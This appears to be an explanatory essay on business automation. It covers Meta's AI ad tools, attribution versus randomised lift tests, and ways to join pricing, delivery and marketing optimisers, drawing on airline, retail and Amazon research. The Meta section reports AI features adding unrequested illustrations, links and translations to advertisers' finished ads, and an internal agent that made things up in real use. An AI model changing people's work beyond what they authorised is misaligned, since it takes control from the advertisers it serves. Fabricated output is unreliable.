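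Meta automated ad buying first. The trade site PPC Land reports that by the third quarter of 2025, Meta had finished introducing campaigns for sales, apps and sales leads that are automated from the start. According to Marketing Dive, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that its end-to-end AI advertising products, including Advantage+, were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $60 billion. Meta (2026) gives its total revenue for the second quarter of 2025 as $47.5 billion, or $190 billion a year at that rate, so these products accounted for a little under a third. These figures measure spending through the automated tools, and many of the advertisers will still have made their own pictures and text.

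Automation of the creative work came later. In June 2026 Meta announced a tool for making, testing and launching advertisements in one place. eMarketer's *Meta’s AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social’s automation race* describes it as a way to keep advertisements close to a brand's existing style. Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reports that advertisers would only need to provide context and guidance. In October, Meta presented AI agents that create and improve campaigns inside Ads Manager, its control panel for advertisers, according to Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026) reports that some of the newest features, including better conversational guidance, were still in testing that month.

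With a few weeks of 2026 left, Meta has automated the choice of who sees an ad, where it appears and how much to bid, and has tools for most of the creative work. A small business can already leave nearly everything to Meta after supplying a goal, a budget and some material. A version that every advertiser can use by supplying only a web address seems to be further off.

Meta is also trying to automate the work of its own engineers. Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company had set up a test of how well its most advanced model can improve the advertising system on its own. If the model can do this, software will change the advertising system as well as run it.

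Some advertisers have given up more control over their advertisements than they intended. The online bookseller Bookshop.org discovered that one of its Meta advertisements contained an illustration that nobody at the company had made. Rijo reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026) that an account update had switched on an AI feature, which added the illustration to a finished design. The agency Exverus found unrequested links, translations and AI images in campaigns, and withdrew live advertisements to remove them. According to the trade magazine Adweek, Meta's terms from October 30, 2026 make advertisers "solely responsible" for such changes, even when Meta turned the feature on.

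Meta's engineers have been more cautious with one of their own AI agents. It worked in demonstrations but made things up in real use, so they split it into 14 specialised agents. A fixed 1,300-line program now assigns work to them, and a language model does the reasoning in only one of seven steps. Rijo calculates that people still have to significantly edit about a third of the system's changes.

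### Would the buyers have bought anyway?

Platforms usually judge a campaign by *attribution*, meaning they credit a sale to an advertisement if the buyer saw or clicked it shortly beforehand. These sales are easy to count, but some of them would have happened without the advertisement.

For example, suppose that 20 in every 1,000 of the marmalade maker's past customers buy a box if they see the advertisement, and 19 buy one if they don't. Among strangers, 3 in every 1,000 buy with the advertisement and 1 without. The bidding program described earlier pays up to 12p to reach a past customer and 1.8p to reach a stranger. But the advertisement adds only one sale per 1,000 past customers, so showing it to one of them is worth 0.6p. It adds two sales per 1,000 strangers, so showing it to a stranger is worth 1.2p. The program therefore bids nearly seven times as much to reach past customers as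 to reach strangers, even though reaching a past customer is worth half as much.

If the firm spends £20 on showing the advertisement to 1,000 people of each kind, it sells 23 boxes. A platform that counts every sale to someone who saw the advertisement will report a profit of £138 on those boxes. But only three of the 23 sales were extra, and they brought in £18, so the campaign lost £2. The bidder did what its objective required, but the objective was wrong because it included sales that would have happened anyway. A better bidder would find even more people who were already about to buy marmalade.

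In June 2026, Meta announced that advertisers get back an average of $4.13 for every dollar they spend. PPC Land points out that this figure relies on click attribution, which can credit ads for purchases that would have happened anyway, and that it averages more than a million campaigns, so it includes some that did far worse. An earlier claim that Advantage+ shopping campaigns cut the cost of a purchase by 12% is better evidence, because it came from 15 tests against advertisers' usual campaigns. But if the tests counted every recorded purchase, the program could have done well by finding cheaper purchases that would have happened without the ads.

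To measure the extra sales an advertisement causes, a firm has to withhold it from some people at random. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) describes Meta's *lift test*, in which the platform randomly divides users into a group that can see the campaign and a group that can't. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so any difference in purchases beyond chance is due to the campaign.

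Attribution can also miss sales. Somebody may see the marmalade on Instagram and buy a jar in the shop, where Meta has no record of it. Random tests avoid this problem if the firm compares each group's total purchases, wherever they took place, according to *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026). But such tests take work and lose the firm some sales, so advertisers don't run one for every campaign. They are also hard for small firms, because a test would need about 75,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the marmalade maker's three extra sales per 2,000 people.

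The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran the best-known independent test of search advertising in 2012, at the online marketplace eBay. They worked with eBay as the advertiser and had no stake in the search engines' revenue. eBay's own software was managing more than 100 million search keywords and sending bids to the search engines automatically. The economists first stopped the advertisements that appeared when people searched for eBay by name. Ordinary search results recovered 99.5% of the lost visits, because people looking for eBay found it a little further down the page.

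They then turned off eBay's other search advertisements in randomly chosen parts of the United States and compared sales with the rest of the country. Total sales barely changed, and the estimated return on the advertising was minus 63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar. New and occasional customers did respond to the advertisements, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who bought about as much without them. A little-known marmalade maker might do better than eBay, which almost everyone had heard of. Today's bidding programs are also much more capable, but that doesn't fix the problem if they still get credit for sales that would have happened without the advertisements.

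*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) reports 18 rounds of randomized experiments in up to eight markets, in which ordinary attribution again substantially overstated the extra sales from advertising. The size of the overstatement is confidential, and the paper covers advertising channels in general rather than automated campaigns specifically. A model that used experiments to correct the attribution figures reduced the error by 91%. A firm could therefore run randomized tests occasionally and use them to correct the figures its bidder uses every day.

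A simpler remedy is to limit spending on existing customers. Meta is retiring its setting for this. As a workaround, Meta says an advertiser can upload a list of its customers, put them in a separate part of the campaign and cap daily spending there.

### The platform owns the optimiser

The marmalade maker could own its ordering and pricing programs, or at least set their objectives as it likes, but its advertising program belongs to Google or Meta. The platform has the data about viewers, runs the auction and earns more when advertisers spend more. It can also change the program or its settings without asking the advertiser, as happened to Bookshop.org.

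This limits how far a firm can merge advertising with its other functions. When the kettle is fully booked or the ginger marmalade has sold out, the firm can only adjust the controls that Meta provides, for example by pausing an advertisement, cutting a budget or reporting a lower value for each sale, because it can't add its production schedule to Meta's bidding program. Neither platform's program will move money to the other platform, so the firm still has to divide its budget between the two.

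Software can now operate those controls too. Meta (2026) offers a connection that lets outside AI agents manage advertising accounts. The software company Triple Whale has linked it to Moby, which it calls an autonomous operator for online shops, and reports that the agent can make changes, check them and investigate problems. An agent like this could read the marmalade maker's stock figures each morning and lower the advertising budget when jars are running out. Meta's program would still decide who sees the advertisements and how much to bid for each viewer.

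## Why would a firm join its optimisers together?

When one program sets prices and another plans deliveries, both can do their jobs perfectly and the firm can still make less profit than it could have. This happens when one program's decisions create costs that only the other program counts.

Suppose the marmalade maker starts selling gift hampers online. If it charges p pounds, it sells 100 − p hampers a week. Each hamper costs £20 to make. Delivering q hampers costs q²/2 pounds, so one costs £0.50 to deliver and 40 cost £800. The cost per hamper rises because the first few go to nearby houses, while later ones need longer trips, overtime and hired couriers. These costs are for the best delivery plan the logistics optimiser can find.

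Delivery comes out of another budget, so the pricing optimiser counts only the £20. It sets the price p at £60, which maximises (p − 20)(100 − p). The firm sells 40 hampers and the optimiser reports a profit of £1,600, but the firm has £800 left after paying for delivery.

A joint decision would count delivery too. Selling q hampers requires a price of 100 − q, so the firm's profit is:

profit = (100 − q)q − 20q − q²/2 = 80q − 1.5q²

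Profit is highest, at about £1,067, when the firm sells an average of 26.67 hampers a week at £73.33 each. It earns a third more by selling a third fewer hampers.

The fortieth hamper shows where the money was going. To sell it, the firm has to cut the price from £61 to £60 for every buyer, so its revenue rises by only £21. The hamper costs £20 to make, so the pricing optimiser records a gain of £1. But delivering it costs another £39.50, so the firm loses £38.50 on the sale.

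Now suppose a marketing program runs a campaign that brings in 12 more buyers at the price of £60. Each pays £40 more than the hamper cost to make, so the program reports a gain of £480. But delivering 52 hampers costs £1,352, which is £552 more than delivering 40. The firm's profit falls to £728, even before paying for the campaign. A randomised test would not catch this, because the campaign really did produce all 12 extra sales.

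The campaign loses money only because the price stays at £60. If it would bring in 12 more buyers at any price, the pricing optimiser could respond to the stronger demand by charging £66, and the firm would do much better even though that optimiser still ignores delivery. A joint system would do better still:

| Situation | Price | Hampers sold | Profit before campaign costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing ignores delivery | £60 | 40 | £800 |
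| Same, with the campaign | £60 | 52 | £728 |
| Same, with the campaign and a new price | £66 | 46 | £1,058 |
| Joint decision | £73.33 | 26.67 | £1,067 |
| Joint decision, with the campaign | £81.33 | 30.67 | £1,411 |

### Three departments and one airline fare

A large US airline, which chose to remain anonymous, gave economists the code of its pricing program and two years of data on about 300,000 flights. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) used both to work out how the airline sets fares.

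An airline's network planning department chooses the routes and the number of seats. Its pricing department lists the possible fares for each route, often with large gaps between them. Its revenue management department forecasts how many people will want to fly. Each day, a program uses all this to decide how many seats to offer at each fare.

The program builds on a rule that an employee of the British airline BOAC devised in 1972. Suppose a holidaymaker would pay $100 for a seat today and a business traveller might pay $300 for it next month. The airline should keep the seat if the chance of selling it to the business traveller is better than one in three. With more than two fares, the program combines all the higher ones into a single average.

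Hortaçsu and colleagues found several errors that had lasted for years. The program prices each flight as if it were the only one, so it doesn't account for a cheap seat at nine o'clock taking buyers from the airline's own eleven o'clock flight. It also ignores competitors' fares. The pricing department can respond to a competitor by adding a $50 fare to the menu, but if forecast demand is high, the program may offer no seats at that price.

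The menus also didn't match the forecasts. In 98% of the sample, raising the lowest fare would have brought in more money, according to revenue management's own demand model. The program doesn't screen out fares this low, and it offers the lowest one when a flight has plenty of empty seats.

Revenue management knew about this but had no authority over the menus, so its analysts inflated their forecasts. On average, they predicted 15% more bookings than the airline received. The program then held back more seats for later passengers, which pushed fares up. As a result, fares were too low on 38% of flights by the department's own reckoning, when they would have been too low on 98% if the program had always offered the lowest fare.

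The airline's departments were pursuing the same goals, and nothing in their performance measures suggested a conflict. Walsh (2023) reports in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* that Olivia Natan, one of the economists, attributes the fares to teams that make the best choices they can but cannot coordinate. So giving every optimiser in a firm the same objective may not be enough if each controls only one input and takes the others as given.

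The economists then simulated what would happen if the airline corrected its errors. They used 39 routes on which no other airline flew nonstop.

| Change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| Pricing removes the fares that look too low | Falls 5% |
| Revenue management inflates its forecasts less | Falls |
| Revenue management inflates its forecasts by over 50% more | Rises less than 1% |
| Revenue management adopts a much better model of demand | Rises less than 2% |
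| One decision-maker sets fares, with the better model | Rises 14% |

Removing the low fares would backfire because the pricing department would judge them by inflated forecasts. It would remove some fares that were not too low, and the airline would sell almost a quarter fewer tickets. Less inflated forecasts would remove the analysts' correction for the low fares. Each department's error partly made up for errors elsewhere, so neither could do much good by reforming alone. A firm that automates one department at a time could have the same problem if its new program removes a correction that nobody had written down.

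The 14% is probably more than a real airline could gain. The single decision-maker in the simulation also used a better method, which planned ahead and allowed for passengers switching between flights. Its demand estimates were exactly right, because the same estimates were used to generate the simulated passengers. Hortaçsu and colleagues could test only routes with at most two flights a day, because the calculation becomes too large on busier ones. The existing program, which treats every flight separately, already takes more than five hours a day to run.

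Joining the decisions would benefit the airline but not all of its passengers. Leisure travellers would be about 8% better off, because fares would be lower early on, but business travellers would be 23% worse off. The business travellers would lose more than the airline gained, and the total benefit to the airline and its passengers would fall by about 6%.

### Central and local ordering in Ontario

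A merged system may also take decisions away from the people closest to the customers. The Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a chain owned by the Canadian province, lets its store managers decide what to order, though headquarters suggests quantities. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) uses daily records from the chain's 634 stores between 2011 and 2013 to estimate how much it would gain and lose if headquarters placed the orders. The study covers only ordering, so it doesn't show what joining stock decisions to pricing would do.

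Aguirregabiria and Guiton inferred from each manager's orders what the manager seemed to believe about the costs of storing stock, placing orders and running out. The size, location and other features of the stores explained less than half of the differences in these beliefs. The economists treated the rest as managers' misjudgements. Without these misjudgements, the average stock of the products they studied would fall from about 27 days of sales to 22, and the shelves would be empty no more often.

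Headquarters would avoid those misjudgements, but its sales figures were a week old, while a manager could see the same day that a wine was selling fast. In the simulation the two effects nearly cancelled out, and central ordering raised the chain's profit by only about 2%, or 34 million Canadian dollars a year. Local ordering still earned more in a tenth to a quarter of cases.

Even the 2% is an upper estimate, because some of the apparent misjudgements may have reflected things the managers knew. A manager who seems to exaggerate the cost of storage may have a damp cellar that isn't recorded in any database. On the other hand, the week's delay came from headquarters processing the figures, which it received almost at once. A program that updates its forecasts every night would avoid most of that delay, so the case for central ordering is probably stronger now than it was in 2013. Aguirregabiria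 and Guiton preferred a mixture, in which skilled managers keep control of their orders and headquarters orders for the others.

A follow-up study by Guiton found a much bigger loss at the same chain. According to Baggott (2023), managers' bonuses depend on their own stores' profits, so they compete with nearby branches for customers. Guiton estimated that this competition costs the chain about 16% of its profit. The two estimates come from different models, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that who places the orders matters less than whether that person considers the effect on other stores. Guiton proposed giving district managers a bigger role, which does not require a central optimiser.

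Paying people for the results of the whole firm can also weaken their effort. *Managerial Incentives, Operational Decisions, and Firm Outcomes* used data from 75 stores in a department store chain and found that their performance got worse when the chain put more weight on company-wide goals in managers' pay. The study measured sales growth, staff scheduling and productivity store by store, so it could have missed benefits to the chain as a whole. Still, a manager whose bonus barely depends on their own store has less reason to work hard. Software doesn't need a bonus, so a firm can give it a company-wide objective without this loss of effort.

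### Programs that learned apart

Learning programs add a further problem, because each one adapts to whatever the other functions were doing during its training. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Solving Management Problems*, tested this in a simulated shop with several products. One set of decisions was how much of each product to order, and the other was how strongly to recommend each product to each customer. A strong recommendation shifted demand between products by making the customer more likely to buy one instead of another.

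The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three programs. The first learned both to order stock and to recommend products. The second learned only to order stock, while the recommendations were random, and the third learned only to recommend products, while the orders were random. The researchers then combined the second and third programs, without further training, and compared their profits with those of the first over many runs.

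The program that had learned both jobs together earned more, and its results varied less. Combining the two programs that had each learned one job could make things worse, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to mismatches between supply and demand. For example, a stock program trained only with random recommendations learns to order for fairly even demand. If the recommendation program then steers most customers towards ginger marmalade, the ginger runs out and the orange piles up.

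The test put the specialists at some disadvantage. A real firm would normally train its stock program on records of what its recommendation program had done, not on random recommendations. The specialists might also have adjusted to each other if the researchers had let them keep learning. The result is a reason not to buy two good programs and just switch them on together, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much joint training helps. Jiang and colleagues show the results as distributions and don't report an average gain.

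### One person, two decisions

*Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people who set both price and stock don't connect the two decisions very well. A small firm may therefore not avoid these problems by giving both decisions to one person.

In the experiment, 192 students played a selling game for 50 rounds in changing pairs. Both sellers first chose a price. The seller with the lower price faced average demand of 100 units and the other faced 50, with actual demand varying randomly around these averages. After seeing both prices, each seller decided how much to stock. Unsold units were worth nothing.

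A seller who charges more should hold more stock, because each missed sale loses more money while an unsold unit costs the same. In one version of the game, a unit cost 3 tokens and demand could be up to 40 units above or below the average. For the dearer seller, the best order was:

order = 50 + 40 × (1 − 6 / price)

This gives 60 units at a price of 8 and 70 at a price of 12. The students' orders, however, stayed close to average demand whatever the price. Across the experiment, they ordered about 0.2 more units for each extra token on the price, which is too little to distinguish from zero. They did not learn to connect the two decisions in later rounds.

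So having one person make both decisions does not necessarily join them, whereas an optimiser with the right formula would adjust the order every time. In the version above, the sellers who charged more ordered about 51 units on average, while the best order at a price of 9 is about 63. But by the study's own formula, ordering 51 instead of 63 at that price loses only about 4% of the expected profit. Experienced buyers might also do better than students, although a buyer with thousands of products has much less time to think about each one.

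### When it is better to keep the functions apart

The gain from joining functions depends on how strongly they affect each other. If delivering the hampers cost a tenth as much, the pricing optimiser would still charge £60 and the firm would make £1,520 a week. A joint decision would raise that to about £1,524, but the extra £4 would not justify building and maintaining a merged system. If delivery cost the same for every hamper, the firm could get the full benefit of joining by adding that amount to the £20 in the pricing program.

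Separate functions also stop some errors from spreading. Suppose somebody enters delivery costs that are ten times too high. If the optimisers are separate, the hamper price doesn't change, because the pricing optimiser never uses the figure. A joint system would raise the price to £93.33, sell fewer than seven hampers and make about £467, less than the £800 the separate optimisers earned. With the other figures correct, though, the joint system does better than the separate ones unless its estimate of delivery costs is more than four times too high. Real merged systems use many more figures that could be wrong, and joined programs can also amplify each other's errors over time.

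Local knowledge is most valuable when conditions are changing quickly. Aguirregabiria and Guiton cite research on firms in 11 countries, which found that those that had given more power to plant managers came through the Great Recession better than similar centralised firms. Software can reduce this advantage by collecting local sales figures faster. But it can't use what nobody records, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge that the road outside will be closed on Saturday.

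A firm with separate functions can also tell more easily who is responsible for a bad result. If delivery costs rise while the number of hampers stays the same, the logistics manager has to explain why. When a merged system changes the price, the stock and the advertising on the same day, the firm will find it much harder to tell which change caused a fall in profit. But separate targets can also reduce profit. The airline judged its analysts partly on the accuracy of their forecasts. Hortaçsu and colleagues think this is why the analysts quickly corrected very inflated forecasts, even though the simulation suggested that more inflation would have earned the airline slightly more.

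For some firms the full joint problem is too big to solve. Even for the smallest flights in the airline study, choosing between two prices for each type of fare and deciding how many seats to sell at each gives a number of combinations more than a thousand digits long. Job advertisements show that all the major airlines divide the work in the same way, as do hotel chains, cruise lines and car-hire firms. Much of this division began as a way to make the problem manageable, and it persists partly because outside booking systems need a fixed list of fares.

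The marmalade maker could also get most of the gain by sharing one number. Suppose the pricing optimiser adds last week's average delivery cost per hamper to the £20. After a few weeks the price settles at £68, and the firm sells 32 hampers and makes £1,024. That recovers £224 of the £267 a week it was losing. It doesn't recover the rest because the average is lower than the cost of delivering one more hamper, which a well-chosen internal price would pass on.

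## How could the separate optimisers be joined?

A firm can replace its optimisers with one program that makes every decision, keep them and link them by internal prices, or put a team of AI agents in charge of them. Any of these would work for the hamper business, whose problem can be solved with one line of algebra. The three options differ much more for a firm with thousands of products and software that it can't easily rebuild.

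### One program for every decision

A single program could compare whole plans, each with its own prices, orders, advertising and deliveries, and choose the most profitable. But the number of plans grows very quickly as weeks and products are added. Suppose the marmalade maker chooses among 20 prices and 20 order quantities each week. One product then has 400 combinations for one week, 160,000 for two weeks and 25.6 billion for four. Two products that affect each other's sales have more than 600 billion billion combinations over four weeks.

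Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing and Replenishment*, prove that the work of finding the exact best plan grows in this way, and that changing market conditions multiply it again. They also show why a common shortcut can fail. The shortcut is to start with any plan, make small changes and keep the ones that raise profit. Profit has a single peak when only the price or only the amount of stock varies. When both vary, there can be several peaks, and the search may stop at a lower one.

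Their own method uses reinforcement learning with two neural networks, one for the price and one for the order. Both receive the same reward, the profit on the product. During training, a third network uses information about the whole situation to estimate future profit, which helps in evaluating each decision. One of the two deciding networks learns after every simulated run and the other only after every few runs. The slower one can therefore adapt to a network that has nearly stopped changing, which keeps the two from constantly readjusting to each other. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the method offers only a good plan, which may not be the best one. A version with one network for both decisions learned at about a fifth of the speed, so dividing the work helped even in this joint system.

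In a simulated market based on Amazon sales data, the two networks earned about 31% more than the strongest standard rule when orders had no fixed cost, and 37% more when they did. With demand learned from Saudi sales records, a version that priced and ordered three related products made about three times the profit of the best rule. However, the standard rules also set price and stock together, so these results show that learning beats simple rules but provide little evidence about the value of joining the two decisions. The simulated shop that Jiang and colleagues built is a better test of that. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that three products is few for an online retailer, and the design is still experimental.

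Larger systems avoid exponential growth in computation by splitting the problem up. *Multi-Echelon Inventory Management for a Non-Stationary Capacitated Distribution Network* (Maggiar, Song and Muharremoglu, 2022) describes a way to plan stock for thousands of products that pass through central warehouses to local ones. The method treats each product's route from supplier to customer as a separate problem, then combines the resulting stock targets. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of stages on a route. In a test at a large grocery retailer, a version of the method raised sales and reduced stock at the central warehouse. It assumes that customers wait for sold-out items, which most online shoppers won't do. The separate plans must also fit within the same warehouses, which is usually done by putting a price on the space.

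### Separate optimisers linked by internal prices

In the hamper business, the shared resource is delivery. Delivering q hampers costs q²/2 pounds, so when the firm delivers q hampers a week, one more costs about q pounds. The logistics optimiser reports this *marginal cost*, and the pricing optimiser adds it to the £20 that a hamper costs to make. With a delivery charge of c pounds, it maximises:

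(p − 20 − c)(100 − p)

The best price is 60 + c/2, at which the firm sells 40 − c/2 hampers. Logistics then works out the marginal cost of delivering that number and reports it, and pricing responds again:

| Round | Delivery charge | Price | Hampers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £60 | 40 |
| 2 | £40 | £80 | 20 |
| 3 | £20 | £70 | 30 |
| 4 | £30 | £75 | 25 |
| 5 | £25 | £72.50 | 27.5 |
| Eventually | £26.67 | £73.33 | 26.67 |

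The error halves each round, and the exchange settles on the same plan as the joint decision, with the same profit of £1,067. At that point, one more hamper would add just enough revenue to cover the cost of making and delivering it, so neither optimiser changes its plan. This works without giving the pricing optimiser data on where the vans go or the logistics optimiser data on how buyers respond to prices.

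The charge exists only for this calculation. If the firm credited it to the logistics department, the department would appear to take in £711 a week and spend £356. The surplus would come from charging every hamper as much as the most expensive one, not from good management.

The exchange can also move the firm away from the best plan. Suppose delivery costs rise more steeply, so that delivering one more hamper costs £2.50 times the number delivered. The best plan is now about 17.8 hampers. If the firm starts nearby, at 20, logistics reports a charge of £50 and pricing cuts sales to 15. The charge then falls to £37.50 and sales rise to 21.25, followed by 13.4, 23.2 and 11.0. The swings widen until the firm alternates between selling 40 hampers and selling none.

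Moving only halfway to the new answer each time fixes this. Starting from 20 hampers, the pricing program calculates 15 but moves to 17.5. Its next calculation gives 18.1, so it moves to 17.8, almost exactly the right answer. If one more hamper cost over six times the number delivered, the answers would swing ever wider even with half steps, and the programs would have to take smaller steps. The firm should also let the programs finish this exchange before it changes the price on its website, or customers will see every swing.

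### Where the method comes from

In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method, now called Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, for planning problems too large to solve in one piece. A master program sets prices for shared resources, and each division returns its best plan at those prices. The master program then blends the plans it has collected and sets new prices. It has to blend them because costs in these problems rise in proportion to quantity, so a tiny price change can switch a division from using none of a resource to using as much as it can.

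The Hungarians János Kornai and Tamás Lipták, who were working on national economic planning, published a method in 1965 that sends the messages the other way round. The centre gives each sector a quantity of every resource, and the sectors report how much one more unit of each would be worth to them. The centre then moves resources to the sectors where they are worth most. For the hamper business, this would mean giving the pricing optimiser a quota of deliveries and having it calculate how much another delivery would earn.

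Amazon has a related modern method called *consensus planning*. *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (Maggiar, Dicker and Mahoney, 2024) adapted it to large existing systems that would be expensive to rewrite. A coordinator passes proposed plans and prices between the programs until they agree. Some programs receive a price and return a plan, as the hamper pricing optimiser does. Others receive a plan and return the cost of changing it, as the logistics optimiser does. A third kind receives both a price and a proposed plan, and is penalised for departing from that plan.

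The penalty works like the half steps. If the hamper pricing optimiser has to subtract the square of any change in quantity from its profit, it moves exactly halfway. Maggiar and colleagues prove that the exchange reaches the best joint plan under certain conditions, including that prices don't move too fast and that costs are *convex*, meaning each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before.

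Real delivery costs often break the second condition. Suppose the marmalade maker's only delivery cost is hiring vans, at £300 a week for each van, and each van holds 30 hampers. When the firm sells 40 hampers, the second van is mostly empty, so one more delivery costs nothing. Logistics reports a charge of zero, pricing keeps the price at £60, and the firm makes £1,000. If it sold 30 hampers at £70, it would need only one van and make £1,200. Exchanging prices can't lead to this plan, because the delivery charge reflects only the cost of the next hamper. A program that compared whole plans would find it.

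In *The Price of Simplicity*, John, Shah and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a firm can lose by leaving such decisions unconnected. They study several locations that order stock separately but share the cost of ordering. If the cost per unit is constant, the firm loses nothing by using separate rules. If the cost per unit varies between £2 and £4 depending on the total order, the best separate rules can cost up to twice as much as the best joint plan. The same limit applies to two shops that could share a van with a fixed hire charge. In simulations the losses were much smaller than these limits, but still large enough to matter.

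Internal pricing is the only one of these designs with good evidence of use at scale. Maggiar and colleagues list uses for consensus planning at a large online retailer, including matching purchases to warehouse space and sharing transport between delivery stations. Amazon Science lists a 2024 talk by Garrett van Ryzin that describes consensus planning as a market-based approach to coordination at Amazon. However, these uses join parts of logistics and don't extend to advertising or the prices that customers pay.

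### Amazon's neural coordinator

To stop Amazon's buying networks from overfilling a warehouse between them, *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* proposes a *neural coordinator*, a network that sets a price for storage each week. The buying program for each product then maximises:

sales revenue − purchase cost − storage price × space used

When space is scarce, the coordinator raises the storage price, and the buying programs order less of the products that earn little for the room they take up. A fast-selling product can still be worth ordering, and nobody has to rank the products or give each one a quota.

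An order placed today might arrive five weeks from now, so the buying programs need a forecast of the price of space at that time. The coordinator, which sets that price, forecasts it from totals for the whole product range, such as current stock, recent orders and expected demand, along with storage limits and upcoming holidays.

The usual method is *model predictive control*. Each week, a program uses fresh data to simulate the weeks ahead, searches for storage prices that would keep stock within the limits, and applies the first of them. This works with a simple ordering rule that needs only a demand forecast, but Amazon's buying networks also use figures such as visits to each product's page, which the program would have to simulate too. The neural coordinator avoids this by learning directly which prices would have kept past orders within the limits.

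Prices from the usual method are also "notoriously volatile", according to the researchers, who show examples from a live system at a large online retailer where the forecast price for a given week changes a lot as that week approaches. The neural coordinator's forecasts seemed to change only unpredictably, as good forecasts should. If a forecast will predictably rise next week, it should already be higher today.

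Testing the coordinator was difficult because Amazon has sales histories for a huge number of products but only one history of its warehouse capacity. The researchers generated 100 artificial histories, with sudden jumps as space became available or disappeared. They trained the networks on sales of 250,000 products from 2017 to early 2020 and tested them on sales from May 2022 to May 2023. The table shows the results when the test started with the stock Amazon already had:

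| Measure | Base-stock rule with the usual method | Buying network with neural coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount over the storage limit | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Weeks more than 10% over the limit | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| Reward (base-stock rule without limits = 100) | 99.1 | 100.7 |

The new combination kept to the limits much better and earned slightly more reward. But the researchers had changed both the buying program and the coordinator. Without any limits, the buying network already scored 102.1, so the extra reward probably came from better buying. The reduction in overfilling is more attributable to the coordinator.

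The test also treated every product as the same size and set no limit on how many goods could arrive in a week. Its artificial limits on space were often tighter than real ones, since a retailer that short of space would build more. The test used past data, whereas the volatile prices came from a system in use.

### A team of AI agents

A firm could also give its managers' roles to AI agents. Logistics, pricing and marketing agents would report to a chief agent, and all of them could use the existing optimisers as tools. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop organised in a similar way. Its agents have permanent roles and see different information. They discuss what to do, their approved decisions take effect in a simulated market, and they see how the market responds in the next round.

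Optimisers linked by internal prices exchange only numbers, such as a charge of £30 and a plan for 25 hampers, whereas AI agents can exchange explanations. A logistics agent could report that a driver is ill and that only 20 hampers can go out before Thursday. The chief agent could then use the pricing optimiser to find the best price at which to sell 20, which is £80. An internal price could lead to the same decision, but only if somebody had already built driver illness into the logistics model.

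Words are also less exact. A message that delivery is "expensive this week" leaves the pricing agent to guess the amount, and there is no proof that a discussion will settle on the best plan. Separate advisers may not even help. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, a 2026 benchmark, gives a chief-executive agent advice from other executives but leaves open whether making each adviser a separate agent would improve or harm the chief executive's decisions.

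One sensible division is to let the agents interpret the situation and the optimisers do the sums. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) argues for this, and calls the profit lost by relying on a language model's own reasoning a "hallucination tax". Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested the idea on stock ordering. They compared an ordering formula, a language model and combinations of the two in 1,320 cases:

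| Who decides the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 |
| Formula, using the language model's estimates | 0.501 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.538 |

The best combination scored 21% higher than the formula alone. The language model detected sudden changes in demand, accounted for the swimwear season and inferred that some orders had been lost. The formula was better at allowing for long delivery times, while the model sometimes failed to count orders in transit or treated random variation as a real change. The simple formula gave old and new sales equal weight, so a better forecast might have closed some of the gap. However, the scores are for Gemini 3 Flash, a small, fast model that newer ones have far surpassed.

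*OR-License* (2026) found that agents used general-purpose optimisation software in 78% of its business planning tasks, compared with 93.5% for a human expert. The expert was also more likely to invent a simpler objective for part of a problem, while the agents more often checked their plans against the full business objective. Such checks could be useful in a merged system, where a department's own target can mislead.

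A product from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, resembles this design but covers only supply-chain work. Its AI agents use more than 25 specialised tools to sort through thousands of exceptions and recommend what to do, then carry out only the decisions that a planner approves. There is no comparable evidence of agents running pricing, production, logistics and marketing together at a large firm.

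### Data, money and timing

All three designs need data that mean the same thing everywhere. If pricing counts a hamper when the customer pays and logistics counts it when the van leaves, their figures for the same week will differ, and the delivery charge will be wrong. A single program needs all the firm's data in a consistent form, while programs linked by internal prices need this only for the data they share, such as the number of hampers delivered each week. Internal prices are therefore much easier to add to old software.

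The parts must also measure success in the same unit, and money is the obvious choice. Alibaba's fixed trade-off between stock-outs and turnover time is enough for ordering stock, but a pricing program would need the cost of each in yuan. The timing of the money also matters. The grocery system that Maggiar and colleagues designed maximises *net present value*, in which a pound next year counts for less than a pound today.

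Some effects are very hard to put in money terms. A high price may raise profit this week and drive a loyal customer away next year. An Amazon job advertisement on the Amazon Science website calls estimating the long-run customer value of a pricing decision "genuinely hard" and says measuring it rigorously is an unsolved problem. It adds that most pricing teams use short-run measures instead. A merged system with a short-run objective would apply it to stock and advertising as well as prices.

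The functions also work at different speeds. Software can change an advertising bid in a fraction of a second and a price in minutes, while a production plan may last a month. Even within one supply chain, a firm may order from suppliers on Sundays and restock its local warehouses on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. Maggiar and colleagues let each stage have its own timetable, and the neural coordinator handles the delay by forecasting prices. The right internal price can also depend on the speed of the decision. When the marmalade maker decides whether to hire a van for the week, it has to count the whole £300, but once it has hired the van, an extra hamper costs nothing to deliver until the van is full.

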